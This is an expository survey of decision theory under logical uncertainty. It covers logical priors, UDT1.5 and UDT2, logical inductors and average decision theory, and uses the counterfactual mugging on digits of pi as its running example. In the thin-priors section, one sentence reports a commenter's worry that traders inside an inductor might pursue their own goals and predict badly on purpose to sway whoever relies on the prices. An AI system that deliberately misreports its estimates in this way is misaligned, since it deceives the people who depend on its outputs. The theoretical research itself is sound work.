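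1. It substitutes itself into each model and keeps those for which |E[e(agent)] − E[U]| < δ, where δ shrinks towards zero over the rounds. This "reality filter" removes models that are wrong about the payoff the agent actually gets.
2. For each remaining model, it estimates how much it could earn by picking the best option from a fixed list if that model were right.
3. It adopts the model that promises the most, and acts on it.

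Suppose that the agent has been taking both boxes and getting $1,000. The true model passes the filter because it predicts this result. It also implies that "always take one box" would earn $1,000,000, since substituting this option changes the prediction as well as the action. The agent therefore takes one box and gets the $1,000,000. A rival model in which the opaque box is always empty then fails the filter. The agent needs no experiments and never has to pretend that it doesn't know what the predictor will do.

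Diffractor claims only that the agent settles on one box if it learns to use the true model. A model in which the box is always full could make this difficult, because it would match reality as long as the agent took one box but would predict a payoff of $1,001,000 for taking both. The filter would detect the error only after the agent had started to act on it.

In the mugging, the same filter works against paying. A model that averages over both parities might give paying a value of $4,950, but if the agent pays on an even digit, it gets −$100 and the model fails. A model in which paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing survives. Diffractor states that an agent using the theory doesn't pay. The agent can account for how its policy affects a prediction because that effect appears in the payoffs it actually receives, but the reward for paying belongs to a case that does not affect those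 payoffs.

Another limit is that the theory works only with a finite list of models, because its optimism is dangerous with an infinite one. If a button gives electric shocks, an infinite list always has another model in which the shocks stop after one more press and rewards follow forever, so the agent keeps pressing. The theory also treats each choice separately and can't be used to plan a sequence.

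The agent also does badly on the evil problem. If it takes the shiny box with probability p, the plain box appears to be worth $1,000 × p and the shiny one $10 + $1,000 × (1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.505, and each box then appears to be worth $505. But the agent averages only about $5, because Omega always puts the $1,000 in the box the agent doesn't take.

Diffractor also found an error in the original proof that the theory does at least as well as every option on its list. The proof assumed that a random mixture of two equally good options is as good as either one. In a game where the agent must match an opponent who randomises in the same way, each fixed option always wins, but an even mixture wins only half the time. Diffractor proposed a replacement theorem for a narrower class of problems but could neither prove nor refute it.

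One of the theory's inventors suggested in the comments that an agent using the theory could be made to pay in the mugging by adding a brief first stage that chooses which agent to run, much as Slepnev proposed for logical inductors. The inventor found this somewhat unsatisfying because there is no standard way to decide how much less power the first stage should have.

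## What prior over mathematics could an agent commit to?

An agent that uses a brief first stage of reasoning to choose for a later stage needs probabilities to base that choice on. In the logical mugging, these must give some weight to the parity that the digit doesn't have. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, Slepnev guessed that a suitable "logical prior" might be a probability distribution over theories, including inconsistent ones that the agent's creators couldn't yet recognise as inconsistent. The first attempts started with distributions over consistent theories, because logicians already knew how to build them.

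### Coherent distributions over sentences

Let T be a theory such as Peano arithmetic, and let P assign a number between 0 and 1 to every sentence in T's language. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call P coherent with respect to T if it meets two conditions:

1. If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

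Other familiar rules follow from these. For example, φ and "not φ" can't both be true, and "φ or not φ" is a theorem, so P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1. If φ implies ψ, then φ and "not ψ" can't both be true, so the probability of "φ or not ψ" is P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ). This can't exceed 1, so ψ is at least as probable as φ.

Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent P amounts to a random choice among complete and consistent extensions of T. A complete theory contains either φ or "not φ" for every sentence φ. P(φ) is the chance that the chosen theory contains φ. Every theory that could be chosen contains everything that T proves.

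### Adding random axioms

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), builds such a distribution one sentence at a time. A simple random grammar generates sentences, with short ones more likely than long ones, and each sentence is added to a theory unless it contradicts those already accepted. The process never stops, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that it is ever accepted. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent theory, so it is certain to be accepted eventually and gets probability 1, while a refutable sentence gets probability 0.

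Slepnev describes a similar construction that Fallenstein and the researcher Paul Christiano found. It starts with an empty theory and goes through all possible axioms in turn. If the theory already proves or refutes an axiom, nothing changes. Otherwise, the process randomly adds either the axiom or its negation.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) draw this kind of process as a tree. At the nth level, each branch splits into two, one adding the nth sentence and the other adding its negation. The root has weight 1, and each branch divides its weight between its two new branches, giving none to a branch that contradicts itself. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the branches that contain it. Every coherent distribution can be represented by such a tree. The tree isn't an algorithm, because no program can tell in every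 case whether a branch contradicts itself.

Suppose we start with Peano arithmetic (PA) and the first sentence on the list is Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), so the branch forks, and splitting the weight equally gives each side one half. Suppose the second sentence is "the 10,001st digit of pi is odd". PA proves this by calculating the digit, which is 5, so both branches add the sentence, and a branch where the digit is even gets zero weight.

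A coherent distribution thus allows uncertainty about sentences that the axioms leave open, but not about anything a finished calculation would settle. The remaining uncertainty cannot serve as the coin in the mugging. If Omega used Con(PA), for example, it could not determine by any calculation in PA whether to ask for $100 or pay $10,000.

### Weights that never recover

Coherence also says little about how to divide the weight at each fork, and a poor choice can do permanent damage. Hutter and colleagues take the sentences "raven 1 is black", "raven 2 is black" and so on, and split the weight evenly every time. After n black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is

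2^−(n+1) / 2^−n = 1/2

however large n is. The probability that all ravens are black is zero from the start, so no number of black ravens can raise it.

Hutter and colleagues prove that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for a prior's probability of each general law that could hold to approach 1 as confirming cases accumulate. First, the prior must give nonzero probability to every sentence that could be true in a world where the language can name enough objects to tell any two properties apart. Second, its probability for "everything has this property" must be the limit of its probabilities for "the first n things have it" as n grows. Priors that meet both conditions exist. Under Demski's prior, the probability of a general law need not approach 1 as confirming cases accumulate, which Demski thinks fits the meaning of first-order logic but is undesirable for some purposes.

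The usual argument for coherence is also weakest for the sentences a coherent distribution can be uncertain about, which are those the axioms leave open. This Dutch book argument shows that someone with incoherent probabilities would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but nobody can ever settle a bet on such a sentence. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* concludes that for these bets the argument supports only a weaker rule, P(φ) + P(ψ) ≤ P(φ or ψ) when φ and ψ exclude each other. Many incoherent distributions also obey this rule.

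### Stopping the construction early

Nobody can compute Demski's distribution exactly, but his program can approximate the probability P(A) that it gives a sentence A. The program builds a random list of sentences, spends a time t looking for contradictions in it, and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. When the list contains either A or "not A", the program records which one and starts a new list with a slightly larger t. The proportion of lists that contain A approaches P(A).

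While t is small, the program can't calculate a distant digit of pi, so some lists will contain "the digit is odd" and others will contain "the digit is even". Demski points out that the approximation treats a theorem with a very long proof the same as a sentence with no proof. An agent could therefore stop the program early and use its probabilities at that point as a prior.

But there is no guarantee that these figures are any good. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an approximation can give a theorem arbitrary probabilities right up to the moment it finds the proof and still be coherent in the limit. If it happens to give an odd digit a probability of 0.5%, paying in the mugging is worth

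10,000 × 0.005 − 100 × 0.995 = −$49.50

and the agent refuses.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a stricter condition called inductive coherence. If a reasonably fast program can list groups of three sentences, of which exactly one in each group is provably true, the approximation's probabilities for each group must approach a sum of 1, even if the proofs are far too long for the approximation to find. One of the three sentences can be a contradiction, so the condition also covers pairs such as "digit number 2^n is even" and "digit number 2^n is odd". This rules out giving both a probability of 90% forever, but it doesn't require each probability to approach one half.

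To meet the condition, they use a modified version of Demski's construction, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* also describes. It draws random programs instead of random sentences. Each program may print an endless list of sentences, which the process keeps only if they are all consistent with what it has already accepted. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that, although the process favours short programs, it does not learn about the world as well as Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. The argument is a proof sketch with an acknowledged gap.

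### Theories with no short contradiction

People often hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. In an example Demski borrows from Gaifman, the mathematician Marin Mersenne wrongly believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication, this implied that 0 = 1, but the contradiction took too many steps to derive to affect his reasoning. Gaifman suggested assigning probabilities only to a limited set of sentences, and requiring consistency only for chains of deduction that stay inside the set. If the set contains "the digit is odd" but not the intermediate steps of the calculation, that sentence can have a probability of one half.

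At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in September 2013, Slepnev, Christiano and others tried a related idea. They called a theory locally consistent if it has no short proof of a contradiction, for some reasonable definition of "short". They proposed adding random axioms as before, but checking only for short contradictions. PA plus an axiom stating the wrong parity for the billionth digit of pi would pass, because refuting it takes a long calculation.

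This process can get stuck. Suppose "short" means at most 1,000 lines, T plus A leads to a contradiction in 900 lines, and T plus "not A" does so in 900 as well. The process can't add either one. T itself still passed the check, because refuting it by combining the two arguments takes about 1,800 lines. This never happens with full consistency, since a consistent theory is always consistent with at least one of A and its negation.

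The participants considered revising the earlier probabilities whenever the process got stuck. They dropped the idea because they couldn't see how to guarantee that each sentence's probability would eventually settle rather than swing back and forth forever.

Others kept working on reasoners with limited resources. Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a second workshop that December, imagines a mathematician with a finite memory who keeps only some sentences and their negations in mind. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced a paper by Christiano with a practical algorithm for assigning and revising probabilities of sentences. The main difficulty was relaxing logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner while still letting it draw useful conclusions.

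### Grading theories by the constraints they meet

The second attempt at the September workshop gave each complete theory, consistent or not, a "quality" between 0 and 1, instead of building theories step by step. A theory's quality is the probability that it satisfies a constraint drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution over all the constraints. One constraint might be that a theory containing both φ and "φ implies ψ" must also contain ψ. Consistent theories satisfy every constraint, so they have a quality of 1. A sentence's quality is the highest quality of any theory containing it.

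This gives a definition of a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be so if a false mathematical statement were true. A counterfactually implies B if

quality(A and B) = quality(A)

or roughly, if the most nearly consistent theory containing A also contains B. For example, suppose that "the digit is odd" is false and has a quality of 0.999. If "the digit is odd and the agent pays" also has 0.999, while "the digit is odd and the agent refuses" has only 0.99, then an odd digit counterfactually implies that the agent pays.

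The definition fails for sentences that the axioms leave open. PA can be extended consistently with either Con(PA) or its negation, so both extensions have a quality of 1, as does PA alone. PA therefore counterfactually implies both Con(PA) and "not Con(PA)". An agent whose payoff depended on Con(PA) would conclude that the same action leads to two different payoffs. Because the definition takes only the best theory, it ignores equally good theories that imply the opposite. The random-axiom construction would have divided the weight between them.

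### Sampling random proofs

The third attempt used the lengths of proofs. If an agent doesn't take an action, a spurious proof about that action's payoff usually has to simulate the agent first, while a natural proof can work from the rules of the game. Giving each statement a probability based only on the length of its proof doesn't work, because in a complicated problem all the relevant proofs may be long. Slepnev and Christiano therefore compared lengths among rival statements. If P(L) is the weight of a proof of length L, and the rivals have proofs of lengths L1, L2 and so on, the first gets a probability of

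P(L1) / (P(L1) + P(L2) + …)

Suppose the weight halves with every extra bit. If a natural proof takes 100 bits and its only rival is a spurious proof of 150 bits, the spurious one gets a probability below one in a quadrillion.

This formula resembles Bayes' theorem, and they found a random process that it describes. The process generates random proofs in PA, each with a probability that depends on its length, and discards the invalid ones. It treats each theorem of the form "X implies Y" as an arrow from X to Y. As before, U is the world program and A is the agent's program. The probability that U() = u, given that A() = a, is the chance that a random arrow ends at "U() = u", given that it starts at "A() = a" and ends at some statement about the value of U(). For each action, these probabilities add up to 1. For the action the agent actually takes, the true payoff gets all the probability.

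Randomly sampling proofs from a theory still works if the theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, but some statements need much longer proofs than others. In PA plus the wrong parity for the billionth digit of pi, proving an absurd conclusion generally requires calculating the digit to reach the contradiction, and random sampling will almost never produce a proof that long. Sensible conclusions have much shorter proofs. The agent can therefore sample proofs from several theories T1, T2 and so on, even if some are inconsistent.

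The payoffs need an upper limit. Each extra bit makes a spurious proof less likely, but a few extra bits are enough to specify an enormously larger payoff. Without a limit, rare proofs of enormous payoffs could dominate the average.

### Choosing a program to run

Slepnev's decision rule, UDT1.5, uses these probabilities to choose a program B for the agent to run, so that the agent still calculates the digit when offered a plain bet. Let wᵢ be the weight of theory Tᵢ, and let qᵢ(u, B) be the chance that a random valid proof in Tᵢ proves "if A runs B, then U() = u". Then

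P(U() = u | A runs B) = Σᵢ wᵢ qᵢ(u, B) / Σᵢ Σᵥ wᵢ qᵢ(v, B)

where v ranges over all possible payoffs. The agent does the following.

1. It samples proofs from the theories to estimate these probabilities for different programs B.
2. It looks for the B with the highest expected payoff, Σᵤ u × P(U() = u | A runs B).
3. It runs that program and returns the result. If the agent has made an observation, it passes this to B as an input.

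The idea of choosing a program comes from Dai's UDT2, which he described to a private mailing list in January 2011 and later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. Dai considered two updateless agents playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. One must decide within 10^100 computation steps, and the other has vastly more time. While working out the consequences of its options, the slower agent is likely to simulate the faster one, learn its choice, and defect. Dai wanted both agents to turn themselves into a program K, which simulates the two original agents and cooperates only if both turned themselves into K within a time limit. If the faster agent does this first, the slower one can prove that K will defect against it unless it also becomes K in time.

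UDT2 therefore makes two changes to the earlier theory. The agent chooses a program to become, and it also considers how long to think before the change. Dai suggested interrupting the agent's mathematical reasoning at regular intervals to ask what would follow from becoming each possible program. One option is to carry on thinking and ask again later. In an earlier example of Dai's where this timing matters, Omega simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation takes one box within that time, while the real agent can think for 10^200 steps without penalty. An agent that takes one box after 10^150 steps makes the right choice, but too late for Omega to predict it. Dai first called UDT2 the most promising approach, but by the time he reposted it he was "not very happy with it". UDT1.5 adopts only the first change.

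### One theory for "even" and one for "odd"

Let E be PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is even", and let O be PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of them is inconsistent, but the designer doesn't know which and gives each a weight of one half. In the table, the mugging uses Nesov's stakes, and Omega asks for money if the digit is even. The plain bet has a stake of $100.

| Situation | Program | Payoff in E | Payoff in O | Average |
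|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging | Pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Mugging | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Plain bet | Guess "even" without calculating | $100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Plain bet | Calculate the digit and guess the result | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The last row may look surprising, since a real calculation can't give an even result in one theory and an odd result in the other. Suppose the digit is really even. O has an axiom that the digit is odd and a proof, only a few lines long, that the program calculates digits correctly, so O proves that the program will get an odd result, guess "odd" and win. O can also prove that the result is even by running the whole calculation, but that proof is so long that sampling will hardly ever find it. So before calculating anything, the agent learns that calculating is worth $100. When it then runs the program, the result is "even" and the agent wins.

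A single program can take the situation as input, pay when Omega asks for money, and calculate the digit when someone offers a plain bet. Slepnev wanted a successor that would do both.

More computing power doesn't undermine a UDT1.5 agent's willingness to pay. The agent samples proofs to estimate a fixed quantity in which long proofs always have little weight. Sampling more proofs makes the estimate more accurate, but the inconsistent theory still counts toward the average even after the agent has found the contradiction. In Demski's approximation, by contrast, a longer search eventually eliminates the false parity.

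Slepnev claims that UDT1.5 solves the mugging only "given a suitable prior", and this condition is stricter than it looks. His formula pools the proofs from all the theories before working out the conditional probabilities, so a theory with shorter proofs counts for more. In E, the loss of $100 follows directly from the rules. In O, the $10,000 depends on Omega's prediction, which is likely to need a longer proof. If the proof in O is seven bits longer, and each bit halves its chance of appearing, it appears only 1/128 as often. Paying is then worth

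10,000 × 1/129 − 100 × 128/129 ≈ −$22

and the agent refuses, even though the designer gave the theories equal weights. A simple repair is to work out the conditional probabilities within each theory first, and then average them using the weights. The table assumes that the designer has done this.

### What the designer still has to choose

UDT1.5 leaves the list of theories to the designer. E and O are enough for a single digit, but covering every combination of parities of 100 digits would take 2^100 theories, or about 10^30. It is also unclear how obvious a falsehood the list should include. In PA plus "2 + 2 = 5", a contradiction takes only a few lines, so absurd payoffs also have short proofs and the sampled probabilities mean very little. The method works well when the false axiom is hard to refute and gradually becomes less reliable as refuting it gets easier.

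The proof system also matters, because a fact that takes thousands of lines to prove in one system may take one line in another with an extra axiom or rule. Even with the repaired formula, these differences in length affect how much influence spurious proofs have within each theory. If the system included a table of the digits of pi, a false parity would be as easy to refute as 2 + 2 = 5, and the agent would lose the benefit of its ignorance.

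The weights are easiest to justify for a distant digit, because about half of all digits of pi are even and nobody has a reason to expect one parity over the other. For the first digit of a large power of 2, Benford's law supplies the weights. For a one-off conjecture, there may be no obvious set of similar cases to count. In the comments under his notes, Slepnev asked how an agent could arrive at 50% for a particular mathematical statement. He thought that for anything more complicated than the parity of a digit, the agent would need a prior over inconsistent theories to get the probabilities. UDT1.5 uses a prior over theories but has no procedure for finding its weights.

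## Can logical induction supply the prior?

Logical inductors might supply the weights that UDT1.5 lacks. Garrabrant and colleagues designed them to improve their probabilities the longer they run. A logical inductor gives sensible odds on digits of pi that it can't yet calculate, but it doesn't keep those odds once it has calculated the digit, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to recover them.

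### A market in mathematical sentences

A logical inductor works like a stock market. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the inductor's probability for φ on that day.

A "deductive process" adds newly proved theorems to a list each day. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters. Sentences with longer proofs remain uncertain.

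Traders are programs that look at the history of prices each day and decide how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. They must be efficient, meaning that their running time on day n can't grow faster than some fixed power of n. Their orders must also change continuously as prices change, because otherwise there might be no price that balances the market. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, no price would balance the market. With continuous orders, the trader can't switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does neither.

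We value a trader's holdings on day n under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved by day n and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and assignments, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If "1 + 1 = 2" is proved on day t, the trader has risked at most t × 50 cents. The trader then gains 50 cents a day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor.

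A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of theorems, the trader's shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one large trader, then finds prices at which the large trader has nothing to gain. It is much too slow to use, and they offer it as a theoretical model of good reasoning.

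### Prices for distant digits

An efficient trader has time to calculate the nth digit of pi by day n. To get digits the trader can't calculate in time, Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. Ack grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) already has too many digits to write down.

Suppose the price of "digit number Ack(n, n) is even" keeps dropping to 40 cents. A trader can buy one share at that price, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then buy another. If half of these digits are even, the trader gains an average of 10 cents per share and never has more than one unsettled share at risk. Its profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep underpricing these sentences.

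The theorem behind this example requires that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence of digits in which the share of even digits differs from one half. If this holds, the price of "the digit is even" on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. Under the same kind of condition, the price of "the digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Logical inductors also satisfy inductive coherence, so the prices of "even" and "odd" for the same digit approach a total of $1. If an efficient program lists only theorems, the inductor learns to give each one a high probability by the day it appears on the list, however long its proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

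An agent that used these prices to evaluate the mugging before calculating the digit would therefore value paying at about $4,950. Demski's earlier approximation had no such guarantee.

### Why the agent can't return to an earlier day

Once the deductive process proves that the digit is even, the price of "odd" goes to zero, and paying is worth −$100. An updateless agent needs to choose by the earlier prices. For a Bayesian agent, the beliefs to use are clearly its prior. Its later beliefs are the prior conditioned on what it has learned since, so the prior already determines what it would believe after each possible observation. The agent can therefore use the prior to choose a policy that covers every possible observation.

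As *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out, a logical inductor has no prior of this kind to go back to. Its prices change partly because its traders have had more time to compute, so conditioning the prices of day 10 on the theorems proved by day 1,000 won't generally give the prices of day 1,000.

The early prices may also be poor. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which, on day 17, the inductor assigns "φ and ψ" a probability of 12% but ψ only 1%, because it hasn't yet learned how "and" works for those two sentences. Dividing the first by the second to get the probability of φ given ψ yields 1,200%, so they cap conditional probabilities at 100%.

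A logical inductor's guarantees don't apply to any particular day. If someone set all its prices to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because a single bad day can't give a trader unlimited profits. An agent that chose its policy on day 23 would then have no useful probabilities. Waiting longer should eventually improve the prices, but no computable formula gives the necessary wait in general, and the inductor may learn the digit in the meantime.

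It is also unclear whether an inductor can sensibly answer questions about what would follow from a false mathematical statement. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be an elliptic curve that is not modular. Once the theorem was proved, mathematicians could derive anything from its negation, including 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues think that an inductor probably gives reasonable answers to such questions while the proof is still a long way off, but they have no theorem that guarantees this. To decide whether to pay, an agent that knows the digit is even needs a reliable answer about what would follow if the digit were odd.

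### The hidden bit

The second of Garrabrant's two obstacles is a decision problem in which this missing prior costs the agent money. An agent can take $5 or $10. It knows a bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a predictor doesn't know b. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 if b had been 0. With a reward of $100, the payoff is

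A + 100 × b × q

where A is the amount the agent takes and q is the predictor's probability that the agent takes the $5 when b is 0. If the predictor is always right, the possible policies do as follows.

| Policy | If b = 0 | If b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take $5 if b = 0 and $10 if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Always take $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
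| Take $10 if b = 0 and $5 if b = 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

In Garrabrant's formal version, the agent and the predictor each use a logical inductor and play an endless series of rounds, each with a new random bit. The agent learns each bit before it chooses, while the predictor learns it only much later. The predictor is far more powerful in every other respect, and it knows exactly what the agent would do if given either value of the bit.

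The predictor can even foresee when the agent will explore by acting at random, which the weak predictor in the agent-simulates-predictor problem couldn't do. If the agent didn't know b, it would find that taking the $5 while exploring brought a higher chance of the reward, and it could learn to take the $5.

But the agent does know b. When b is 0, no reward is available, so taking the $10 earns $5 more. When b is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if b were 0. Its present choice doesn't affect that, so taking the $10 still earns $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 almost every time, whatever the bit is. The predictor foresees this, and the agent averages about $10 a round when it could have averaged $57.50.

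Before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit itself to taking the $5 when b is 0, so it isn't reflectively consistent. Garrabrant argues that such situations are common. Someone with nothing to hide may refuse to answer a question, even if refusing hurts them somewhat socially, so that a refusal won't reveal when they do have a secret. Poker players likewise have to consider how they would have played a different hand.

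Ordinary updateless decision theory handles this problem easily because its prior gives each value of b a probability of one half. The bit is random, so both values are logically possible and the agent doesn't have to suppose that a false mathematical statement is true. The inductor-based agent still fails because it learns the bit the same way it learns a theorem, and it has no earlier distribution in which the bit is uncertain.

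### Universal inductors

Garrabrant had hoped that the *Universal Inductors* he defined after the logical induction paper would supply such a distribution. A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, one for each day. Traders can bet on sentences of the form "the nth bit is a 1", and the prices must form a logical inductor whose deductive process never proves anything. *What are universal inductors again* explains that it runs forever without feedback. Each day it gives even odds to any bit too far along the string for its traders to have considered.

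To make a universal inductor reason about PA, we assign each bit to a sentence and condition on the bits for PA's theorems being 1. This works because conditioning a logical inductor on additional axioms gives a logical inductor for the larger theory, as Garrabrant and colleagues proved. Conditioning the same universal inductor on the axioms of set theory gives an inductor that reasons about set theory.

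This looks much more like a Bayesian prior. The prices form a probability distribution every day, so conditional probabilities can't exceed 100%. Theorems enter the distribution only when someone conditions on them, which suggests an agent could remain updateless by choosing a policy before conditioning.

Garrabrant tried to build an agent on this idea. One component proves logical facts, and another chooses a policy, which assigns an action to each list of facts that the first component might produce. For each policy, the second component averages utility over all the bit strings in which it would choose that policy. It adopts the policy with the highest average, and the agent applies this policy to the facts that the first component has actually proved.

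The attempt failed for several reasons, but Garrabrant considered one fundamental. A universal inductor represents uncertainty about which theory is true, but the mugging requires uncertainty about what a computation will output. The inductor can assign a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to the bits of its string following the axioms of PA, but this doesn't give it uncertainty about the digits of pi.

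A logical inductor can learn the digits of pi without being given PA, because a short program prints all of them. A program that prints pi with one wrong digit must also specify where the error goes, which takes about 100 extra bits if the position is a typical 30-digit number. If each extra bit halves a string's weight, as in Solomonoff induction, the string with the error has roughly 10^30 times less weight than the true one, and paying in the mugging is worth almost exactly −$100. A logical inductor needn't use these exact weights, but in the limit it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its Solomonoff weight, and given enough early digits of pi, it predicts the distant ones with confidence.

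Stopping a universal inductor early keeps the digit uncertain, but that uncertainty nearly disappears if the inductor runs long enough. In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen considers the binary digit of pi at position 10^100. We condition the inductor on just enough of PA to define pi and the position. On day 10 it gives each value of the digit a probability of about 50% at best. By day 10^100 it gives the correct value a probability close to 1, even without conditioning on further facts, because the traders have calculated the digit and their bets have moved the price.

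There is also no simple way to remove what the traders have learned. *Doubts about Updatelessness* notes that the traders include every efficient method of calculating pi. Some use standard algorithms, some use algorithms nobody has invented yet, and some run encrypted or check themselves for tampering. Changing the digit consistently would mean changing facts connected to all these methods, then facts connected to those, until most of mathematics was affected. How a universal inductor fares in a mugging depends on how Omega makes such changes.

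### Thin priors

An updateless agent would need a set of early beliefs that already allow for everything it might later compute, so that a policy chosen using those beliefs responds well to each result. Benson-Tilsen calls this a thin logical prior. He describes learning the digit as a change in what the agent cares about, because the agent stops giving weight to worlds with the other parity. The earlier and later agents therefore act as if they had different goals.

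A thin prior should have three properties:

1. Computing it more precisely doesn't bring in new logical facts. If its probabilities for the two parities start at one half, they stay there until the agent explicitly conditions on the digit.
2. It correctly represents what different policies would lead to.
3. It lets the agent use the results of later computations, however long they take.

The first two requirements are hard to satisfy together. Working out what a policy leads to can take a lot of computation, and the prior has to incorporate the results of some calculations but not the result of the one that determines the coin's outcome.

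Benson-Tilsen distinguishes a thin prior from a small prior. A small prior is a limited set of beliefs that the agent computes once and then uses to decide what to compute next. It makes the agent stable in a fairly trivial way, because the agent does whatever looked best when it computed those beliefs. This is close to policy selection. He would accept a small prior if it contained enough knowledge for the agent to learn well from later computations, and if people understood it well enough to predict the agent's behaviour. A thin prior would ideally show more about how the agent will behave over time.

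A thin prior might be a single probability distribution over bit strings. More generally, it might be a rule that takes a list o of supposed computational results and returns probabilities P[o]. Here P[o](φ) is the agent's best guess at whether φ would be true if the computations had turned out as o specifies. If the rule satisfies

P[o and ψ](φ) = P[o](φ and ψ) / P[o](ψ)

then adding a result ψ to the list is ordinary conditioning, and the rule is equivalent to a single distribution. Other rules can violate this equation, so they can represent suppositions that aren't a matter of conditioning.

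In the mugging, P["the digit is odd"] should assign a high probability to the agent receiving $10,000 if its policy is to pay, and a low probability to 1 = 2. A universal inductor can't provide such probabilities after it has calculated that the digit is even. Benson-Tilsen notes that nobody can use it to get a reasonable estimate of the probabilities it would have assigned if a finished computation had come out differently.

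The designer of a thin prior can build in some mathematical facts from the start, and the agent will then refuse to pay in muggings that depend on them. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is fine, because the agent never had an earlier self that was unsure of those facts and would have wanted it to pay. On this view, an agent doesn't have to honour bargains about whether 1 + 1 = 2, which were one of Dai's worries about the paperclip and staple maximisers.

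Benson-Tilsen also suspects that there may be no uniquely correct thin prior, because what would have been true if a computation had gone differently may depend partly on human judgement. A commenter agreed but thought a prior that was merely "not actively bad" should be possible. The commenter was more concerned about how the traders' hidden learning affects the inductor's predictions. Some traders might have their own goals and predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the prices, so the inductor might not deserve trust at a given time even if it has run long enough to learn the relevant facts. In 2019, Demski still knew of nothing that met the ideal of a thin prior.

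### Averaging over a sequence of problems

Demski had tried to do without early beliefs in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017). In his average decision theory, the agent treats each decision as part of an infinite sequence of similar problems and looks for the strategy that does best on average. The theory assumes that the agent can already reliably work out what it would have earned by following another strategy, so it does not address the $5 and $10 problem.

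Let Uᵢ(s) be what the agent would earn on problem i if it followed strategy s throughout. Over the first n problems, the average for s is

ūₙ(s) = (U₁(s) + U₂(s) + … + Uₙ(s)) / n

The agent has a finite list of strategies and a small margin ε. At problem n, it compares the strategies' averages over the previous n − 1 problems. If another strategy's average beats that of its current strategy by more than ε, the agent switches to it. The margin prevents the agent from switching back and forth forever between strategies that do almost equally well.

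Demski proves that the agent's long-run average is at most ε below that of the best strategy on its list, provided that each strategy's average converges and the effects of early mistakes eventually fade. Once all the averages have nearly stopped moving, no strategy can overtake the current one by more than ε, so the agent stops switching. From then on it behaves like a strategy on its list, and earlier mistakes don't affect its long-run average. If the averages take too long to calculate, the agent can use a logical inductor's estimates.

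Suppose problem n is the mugging on the nth decimal digit of pi, with Nesov's stakes. The first ten decimals are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5, of which three are even. Always paying earns $10,000 on each of the seven odd digits and loses $100 on each of the three even ones, for an average of $6,970. As the proportion of even digits approaches one half, the average approaches $4,950. Always refusing averages $0, so the agent pays, even when it knows the digit is even. An agent using asymptotic decision theory considers only the present problem, so it refuses to pay.

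A commenter described the averaging as "artificial logical uncertainty". Demski accepted the description but didn't think of the averaging as going back to earlier beliefs. The agent uses its latest and best estimates, and only acts as if it didn't know which problem in the sequence it was facing. It therefore avoids relying on a logical inductor's poor early prices.

But the agent's answer depends on which sequence the problem belongs to, and the same mugging can belong to many.

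| Sequence of muggings | Average from paying | Average from refusing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every digit of pi | $4,950 | $0 | Pays |
| Only the even digits | −$100 | $0 | Refuses |
| Only the odd digits | $10,000 | $0 | Would pay if asked |

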